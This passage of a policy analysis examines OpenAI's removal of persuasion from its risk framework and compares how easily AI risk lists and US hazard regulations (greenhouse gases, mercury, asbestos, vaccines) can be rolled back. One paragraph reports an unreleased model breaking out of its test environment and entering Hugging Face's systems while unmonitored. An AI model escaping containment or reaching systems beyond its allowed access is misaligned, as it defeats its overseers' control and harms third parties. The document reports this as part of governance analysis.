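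The experimental evidence partly supports this argument, since a persuasive chatbot achieves little without an audience. A defender could add that persuasive skill is useful to teachers, charities and doctors, so a threshold based on skill alone might hold back a model that mostly helps people. Investigators can instead target the users who do harm.

Monitoring works well against organized campaigns but is weaker when one person talks to a chatbot in private. OpenAI can see the conversation but cannot easily tell whether the user has changed their vote or emptied a savings account. Monitoring customers also does not detect a slant the developer has built into the model. By the time investigators find a pattern, people have already been harmed.

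Critics such as Mowshowitz want OpenAI to say in advance what level of persuasive ability would be too dangerous, even if it has to judge this qualitatively. That would match how developers handle other serious risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they tend to include tests before deployment and conditions for halting development. OpenAI uses both tests and monitoring for cyberattacks, so it does not have to choose between them.

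Good monitoring also depends on knowing roughly what a model can do. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported. The incident involved hacking, but a company that doesn't measure how manipulative its models are also has little basis for deciding how closely to watch them.

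OpenAI therefore has a good case for relying mainly on investigations to counter propaganda campaigns, but not for leaving out tests, particularly when Google DeepMind runs them and OpenAI has built a useful one for emotional reliance.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI had a chance to reconsider the removal when it announced changes to its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but it did not mention persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the changes a rewrite, prompted by models that were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put it more mildly, saying the company would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment, which are monitoring, security, and alignment (work to make models behave as intended).

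OpenAI's staffing does not suggest that manipulation will soon return to its Tracked Categories. The company denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. These are the three Tracked Categories. Someone else may be responsible for manipulation, but OpenAI did not name anyone.

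OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out early guidelines for the evidence OpenAI thinks developers should have before continuing a frontier training run. The company said in it that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The November document on managing risk divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. Both documents are mainly about keeping powerful models contained and well behaved, and neither replaces the 2025 list of risks.

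OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It was still using the 2025 categories on 17 November, when it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, as Mowshowitz records. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement.

The rewrite could still settle how manipulation risk is treated. OpenAI has already accepted a definition of the risk in its other framework. To complete the re-listing, it would have to describe how manipulative a model must be before the company has to act, which it did not do in May.

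## How well legal recognition of hazards survives a change of government

OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in a single revision, and European rules later led it to list manipulation in another document. The legal form of a list therefore affects how easily an entry can be removed and whether it comes back. AI risk lists are too new to have been through many changes of government, but other hazards have much longer histories in American law. Officials have tried, with very different results, to undo or weaken the recognition of four of them: greenhouse gases, mercury from power plants, asbestos, and the childhood diseases that the government recommends vaccinating against.

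### The duty to explain a reversal

A new US government may change its predecessor's policies, but federal agencies must give reasons that a court will accept. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has applied that test to policy reversals in two leading cases.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed the repeal of a car safety rule. The Transportation Department had required manufacturers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, but it dropped the requirement after Ronald Reagan took office. It argued that manufacturers would mostly choose belts that drivers could detach and leave detached. The Court found the repeal arbitrary because the department had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. It also held that an agency must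 justify repealing a rule by the same standard as adopting one.

*FCC v. Fox* (2009) made it easier for agencies to reverse their policies. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to act against broadcasters for isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The Court held five to four that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove it better than the old one. The agency must explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

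These rulings limit how an agency can justify a decision more than what it can decide. An agency that loses in court can usually try again with a better explanation. Still, repealing a binding rule takes time, because the agency normally has to propose the repeal, collect comments and answer the serious ones. Opponents can then challenge its written reasons in court.

Voluntary guidance gets little of this protection. Judges generally review only final actions with legal consequences, and nobody has a general duty to follow NIST's AI RMF. Anyone who wanted to challenge the deletion of "climate change" from it would also need *standing*, which means showing a concrete injury that the deletion caused and a court could remedy. Company frameworks get no protection because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only government agencies. OpenAI therefore did not have to consider narrowing its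 persuasion category to manipulation before dropping it, in the way that the Transportation Department had to consider requiring airbags.

### Greenhouse gases

In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the science and concluded in December 2009 that six of them, including carbon dioxide and methane, endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" supported limits on vehicle emissions under three successive administrations, including Trump's first, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

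EPA rescinded its greenhouse gas endangerment finding on 12 February 2026 and repealed every federal greenhouse gas limit for vehicles. Its main argument in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) was that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It relied partly on recent Supreme Court decisions that narrowed agencies' powers. It also argued that the standards were futile because they could not materially affect the global climate.

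With these arguments, EPA did not have to prove that the 2009 science was wrong. Its original proposal had come closer to doing so. The challengers say the proposal based the futility argument on a draft report by a group of climate skeptics, which a district court found had violated transparency laws. In the final rule, EPA said it no longer relied on that report and substituted a new analysis, which the challengers say used previously undisclosed methods and data. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes this complaint from their July motion and dismisses it as trivial. The complaint matters more than Menton allows, because people cannot comment on an analysis they have not seen. But it concerns only EPA's second reason, and the legal argument could succeed without that reason.

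Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued within a week of the announcement, and 24 states followed in March. Both groups filed in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national rules. Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that the court had not scheduled the main arguments by mid-August. The challengers were partly responsible for the delay because they wanted EPA to reconsider first. The litigation was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

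The repeal has been in force since 20 April (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*), so carmakers have no federal greenhouse gas duties while they wait for a ruling. According to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*, the repeal did not change fuel economy standards, limits on other vehicle pollutants, or greenhouse gas limits for power plants and factories. EPA has since repealed part of the power plant limits in a separate rule, which health groups and states are also challenging.

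### Mercury from power plants

Mercury damages the nervous system and builds up in fish. Federal policy on mercury from power plants has changed direction several times since 2000.

| Year | President | Event | Effect on power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Clinton | EPA finds it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate their toxic emissions and lists them as a source | No limits yet |
| 2005 | George W. Bush | EPA reverses the finding, removes the plants from the list and substitutes a trading scheme | A different, partly voluntary system |
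| 2008 | George W. Bush | The D.C. Circuit strikes down the removal and the scheme | Listed again, still without limits under that list |
| 2012 | Obama | EPA issues the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards | Limits, with compliance due by spring 2016 |
| 2015 | Obama | The Supreme Court rules that EPA should have considered cost | Limits stay in force |
| 2016 | Obama | EPA reaffirms the finding after considering cost | No change |
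| 2020 | Trump | EPA reverses the finding again | Limits stay in force |
| 2023 | Biden | EPA restores the finding | No change |
| 2024 | Biden | EPA tightens the standards | Stricter limits and continuous monitoring to follow |
| 2025 | Trump | The president exempts dozens of generating units from the 2024 rule | Two more years under the old limits |
| 2026 | Trump | EPA repeals the 2024 changes | The 2012 standards return |

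The 2005 removal failed because EPA had not met a condition set by Congress. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA may take a category of polluters off the list only after finding that its emissions do not exceed certain health and environmental thresholds. EPA conceded that it had never made those findings, so the D.C. Circuit held the removal unlawful in *New Jersey v. EPA* (2008).

EPA was more cautious in 2020, leaving power plants on the list and keeping the limits even though it decided that regulation was not "appropriate and necessary." It reasoned that the costs were about 1,000 times the benefits it could put a dollar value on, a ratio that excluded the benefits of cutting other pollutants at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Mercury and Air Toxics Regulations* (2020), EPA estimated that the cancer risk was too high to meet Congress's condition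 for removal and thought it "extremely unlikely" that any administrator could lawfully remove the plants. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a law stopping a government from acting on its own reasoning.

That condition protects the listing but not the strictness of the limits. In 2026 EPA argued that the 2024 standards cost too much for the little risk that remained, and that power companies should not bear unnecessary burdens while demand for electricity was rising. It estimated savings of $670 million between 2028 and 2037. It also expected 23% more mercury emissions in 2030 and 2035 than under the 2024 rule, but did not put a dollar value on the harm to health.

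Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, identifies weaknesses in the rule that challengers may use in court. EPA did not explain why it had not evaluated a standard between the 2012 and 2024 levels, although an agency repealing a rule must consider such alternatives. It also cited uncertainty as its reason for not putting a dollar value on health effects that it had valued two years earlier. Nonprofits and states sued in March 2026. In May, the nonprofits asked the court for a six-month pause and EPA opposed it, according to the latest entry in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline.

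### Asbestos

EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. The judges did not deny that asbestos causes cancer. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only raw asbestos that companies were known to import.

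The second Trump administration first moved to reconsider the new asbestos ban. EPA said the reconsideration might take up to 30 months, according to the National Law Review, but then defended the rule instead. In June 2026 a government lawyer told the Fifth Circuit that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it "could ever ban a chemical", according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO, 2026), which was suing to make the rule stricter.

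On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban. Chemical industry groups had asked it to strike down parts of the ban, while a steelworkers' union, ADAO and public health groups had asked for stronger protection. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) held that none of them had standing, so the ban survived without a ruling on whether EPA had justified it. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that it is the first asbestos ban under this law to survive an appeal, and that asbestos already in place from past uses remains unregulated.

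### Childhood vaccines

The childhood vaccine schedule is a list of recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It does not bind parents, but other laws rely on it. Most private insurers must cover recommended vaccines without charge, and a federal program buys them for children who are uninsured or on Medicaid. The states decide which vaccines schools require.

In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the expert committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed replacements. The new committee voted in December to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

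On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11. For the others, including flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A, it now recommends vaccines only for children at higher risk or leaves the choice to parents and doctors. This was mostly a downgrading, because the vaccines stayed on the schedule with weaker recommendations. Officials pointed to other rich countries, especially Denmark, that recommend fewer vaccines, and argued that a shorter schedule would restore public trust. Other countries' schedules are a reason to compare policies, but they are not new evidence that the diseases had become less dangerous to American children.

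Other bodies kept their own lists or quickly created new ones. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a schedule that continued to recommend the vaccines for all children. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii had formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint recommendations, and several northeastern states had formed another. California also changed its law so that insurance coverage no longer depended on the CDC's current advice. The main trade group for health insurers promised that its members would cover everything on the September 2025 schedule until the end of 2026.

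The academy and other medical groups also sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule and most of Kennedy's appointments to the committee, finding that the government had probably failed to follow the procedures the law requires. The order was provisional, and the government said it would appeal.

The ruling suggests that courts will sometimes review official advice if other laws give it practical effects. NIST's guidance has a small effect of this kind, because a Texas law gives companies a defense if they follow NIST's Generative AI Profile. But a company that loses a possible legal defense has a much weaker complaint than a family that may lose free vaccines.

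### What slowed the rollbacks, and what didn't

The condition for removing power plants from the mercury list was the most effective statutory protection, but the same act lets the president exempt a plant from the limits if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. In March 2025 EPA invited companies to apply by email, and Trump exempted 68 coal-fired units in April and six more in July. Commenters pointed out that, by EPA's own findings, 93% of the industry already met the new standard for particles, which makes it hard to believe that the technology was unavailable. EPA also avoided its duty on greenhouse gases by interpreting the act as never having authorized the vehicle limits.

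A long *scientific record* affects which arguments a government can use. EPA justified its 2026 repeals mainly by law and cost, and did not try to show that carbon dioxide or mercury was harmless, presumably because such a claim would be hard to defend under *Fox*. But a government that doesn't need to dispute the science can leave a hazard officially recognized without protecting people from it. People went on being exposed to asbestos during the 33 years between the court's rejection of the first ban and the adoption of the second, although its hazards were well known throughout. They also went on being exposed to mercury from power plants, which were on the mercury list for more than 15 years before the compliance date for their first limits under it.

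Courts have blocked some attempts to remove a rule without repealing it. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to strike down a 2024 soot standard that EPA itself had asked it to invalidate, according to Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. If EPA still wants to get rid of the standard, it will presumably have to repeal it. Courts can also remove protections. In September 2026, two months before it dismissed the asbestos challenges, the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. EPA had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses, according to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. The court also vacated the agency's formal determination that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition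 for Review*.

It also helps to have several independent bodies keeping lists. Doctors who distrusted the CDC's new vaccine schedule could follow another one, written by people the health secretary could not dismiss. But independent bodies may also remove protections. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all of the state's school vaccine requirements. The federal government can also sometimes stop states from setting their own rules. In June 2025, Congress revoked several of the federal permissions that let California set stricter vehicle emission rules than the rest of the country, eight months before EPA abandoned the national limits.

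Industry investment made the 2012 mercury standards hard to attack. In 2018 and 2019, electric industry trade groups and labor unions wrote to EPA asking it to leave the standards in place. Companies had already installed the equipment and worried that a repeal would make it harder to recover the cost. When EPA reversed the finding in 2020, the parties that sued included three utilities and a group of pollution-control suppliers. Asbestos users also adapted. Olin, one of the last American companies to use chrysotile, withdrew its lawsuit shortly before the June 2026 hearing. It was also asking EPA for a two-year extension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*. The industry coalition dropped one of its three claims because affected companies were already complying with the requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition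 Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

Companies tend to defend rules they have already paid to comply with, but not new ones. Rural electric cooperatives and coal producers fought the 2024 mercury standards, and industry groups sided with EPA against pausing the case over the 2026 repeal. In 2020, the Congressional Research Service also recorded fears that some plants would switch off pollution controls they had already bought if a court removed the limits.

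### AI lists ranked by what removal takes

AI risk lists differ greatly in how many people have to agree to remove an entry. The table below runs from the easiest removal to the hardest.

| List | What it takes to remove a risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks that no law requires | A decision by the company's leadership | Outsiders have no right to comment beforehand |
| Institute mandates | An announcement by a minister or agency head | The next minister can do the same |
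| NIST guidance | An instruction from the government and a revision by NIST, which usually publishes drafts | Companies may ignore it, and courts will probably not review it |
| EU Code of Practice | A new version, drafted with companies and outside experts and approved by EU officials | Companies may decline to sign |
| California's frontier AI law | A bill that passes both houses of the state legislature and gets the governor's signature | Congress could override it |
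| EU AI Act | An amendment agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments; for high-risk uses, a Commission decision under strict conditions | The same lawmakers can postpone its duties |

OpenAI's leadership and Peter Kyle made their changes with similar ease, and each change took effect as soon as it was announced. As a minister, Kyle had to answer to Parliament, and Chi Onwurah's committee obtained a fuller explanation from him than OpenAI ever gave. But Parliament had no vote on whether the AI Security Institute should stop working on bias.

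NIST's guidance is harder to change than its voluntary status suggests, since the agency has not finished the revision ordered in July 2025. Congress also requires the framework to address bias, but it set no condition like the one for mercury, so NIST could shorten the discussion of bias to a paragraph and arguably still comply.

The EU code offers intermediate protection because it is voluntary but helps companies comply with a binding law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they sign the code. If the drafters removed harmful manipulation from the code, a regulator could still argue that a manipulative model posed a systemic risk under the act, but a company could dispute this more easily than it can today.

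California's list is in a statute, so neither a new governor nor an agency can shorten it alone. The federal government poses a larger threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, as it did with California's vehicle rules. The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 make an override less likely for now.

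The AI Act has the strongest safeguards because amending it normally takes a majority in the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments, so an election in one country changes little. The act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness, where biased software can do serious harm. Under a provision much like the American condition for mercury, the European Commission may remove a use from that list on its own only if the use no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the national governments can block the decision.

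The removals made or ordered so far at OpenAI, the UK institute and NIST are all from the half of the table with the lists that are easiest to change. This would be expected if legal form matters, but it is weak evidence because the stronger lists are newer and no hostile government has yet controlled the bodies that could change them. The stronger lists also omit much of what the weaker ones have lost. The Californian law, for example, never included misinformation.

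### Duties to publish and justify revisions

California and the EU also regulate how companies revise their own lists. A large developer in California must publish its frontier AI framework and, within 30 days of making a "material modification", publish the new version with a justification. Under the EU code, a signatory gives the AI Office each update to its safety framework, with a record of what changed and why, but the public may see only a summary.

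OpenAI has written these duties into its Frontier Governance Framework. The company promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, and to present such updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It also promises to reassess the framework at least once a year. If OpenAI deleted harmful manipulation from the framework, it would have to explain the deletion to the public and to European regulators.

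OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the document that California's law requires. It could therefore probably remove another category from the Preparedness Framework, as it removed persuasion, without giving the justification that the law requires.

California's duties on developers to explain changes are also much weaker than the rule in *State Farm*. A federal agency has to invite comments before it repeals a binding rule, and a court can reject its reasons afterward. A California developer has to explain itself only after the change, and the justification it publishes does not have to be a good one. "We no longer consider this a priority" might be enough. The law also doesn't define "material modification", so the developer initially decides whether a change needs an explanation.

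Zhu adds that both jurisdictions ask for the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed. A company can explain its new approach persuasively without mentioning that it has dropped a promise, and developers often leave readers to discover such changes themselves. Zhu recommends requiring a complete list of changes. A marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion comes close, and Anthropic has published one with each revision of its main policy since version 2.2. For the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the copy marked all five material changes Zhu found.

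Readers also need the old versions to check what changed. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, and its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a file with altered text under the same address or version label. Federal agencies, by contrast, have to publish rules and repeals in an official journal, where anyone can compare them decades later. Lawyers could challenge EPA's 2026 mercury repeal partly because the agency's 2024 reasoning was still on record.

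### The EU's postponement of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. That year the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. European officials argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that the original timetable would burden European business.

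The first argument is fair, because a company cannot easily follow a rule that nobody has translated into technical requirements. But the postponement shows that even the most durable AI list can weaken without losing an entry. Software for sorting job applicants is still on the list of high-risk uses, but its makers have another 16 months before the act requires them to examine their training data for bias. Similarly, Trump's exemptions left power plants on the mercury list but gave them two more years to meet the stricter limits.

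The EU delayed parts of its AI Act without a change of government in Brussels. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed the act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025. Requiring many people to agree to a change protects a list from one new government, but not from a broad shift of opinion among those people. The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the entry for manipulation. Developers of these models have had duties under the act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

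### Where the comparison fails

The evidence on AI hazards goes back far fewer years than the evidence on toxic emissions from power plants. EPA finished its study of those emissions in 1998, eight years after Congress ordered it, and has added to the evidence since. Most of the large experiments on AI persuasion date from 2025 and 2026. An official who wanted to remove manipulation from a list would have few earlier findings to contradict, so even a strict duty to explain contradictions would be easy to meet.

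AI also changes faster than courts decide cases. The asbestos litigation began in 2024 and ended in November 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 in about the same time. If a court had spent those years deciding whether a regulator was right to drop persuasion from its risk list, the evidence would have been about models that hardly anyone still used. By the time the court restored the entry, the models it mattered most for might already have been released. A lawsuit can still help if a judge suspends the change at the start, as happened with the vaccine schedule.

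AI manipulation is also harder to measure than air pollution. Two inspectors who measure the emissions from the same chimney should get about the same result. The results of OpenAI's persuasion tests depended on whether a model happened to ask for two dollars. EPA cited uncertainty as a reason for not putting a dollar value on the harm from mercury, which scientists have studied for decades. A government or company would have much better grounds for citing uncertainty about manipulation.

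AI developers would have less reason to defend AI rules than the utilities had to defend theirs in 2018, though developers that have spent heavily on complying with the EU code might still want their rivals to bear the same expense. A power company that has bought a filter cannot get its money back, so it may prefer that its competitors have to buy one too. The tests and monitoring that keep a risk on an AI developer's list are mostly running costs, which the developer saves as soon as it stops them.

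These differences make recognition of AI risks easier to undo, but they also make permanent entries less attractive. Asbestos fibers are as dangerous today as they were in 1989, whereas a description of a dangerous AI model can be out of date within a year or two. A statute that named a particular test or level of ability could force developers to keep measuring something that no longer mattered, much as saccharin kept its warning label for years after the evidence had stopped supporting it. The mercury provision suggests a way to limit that problem, because it allows removal only after officials establish what the law specifies in advance. An AI law could do the same, though someone would have to write a threshold for manipulation, which OpenAI has not yet managed to do.
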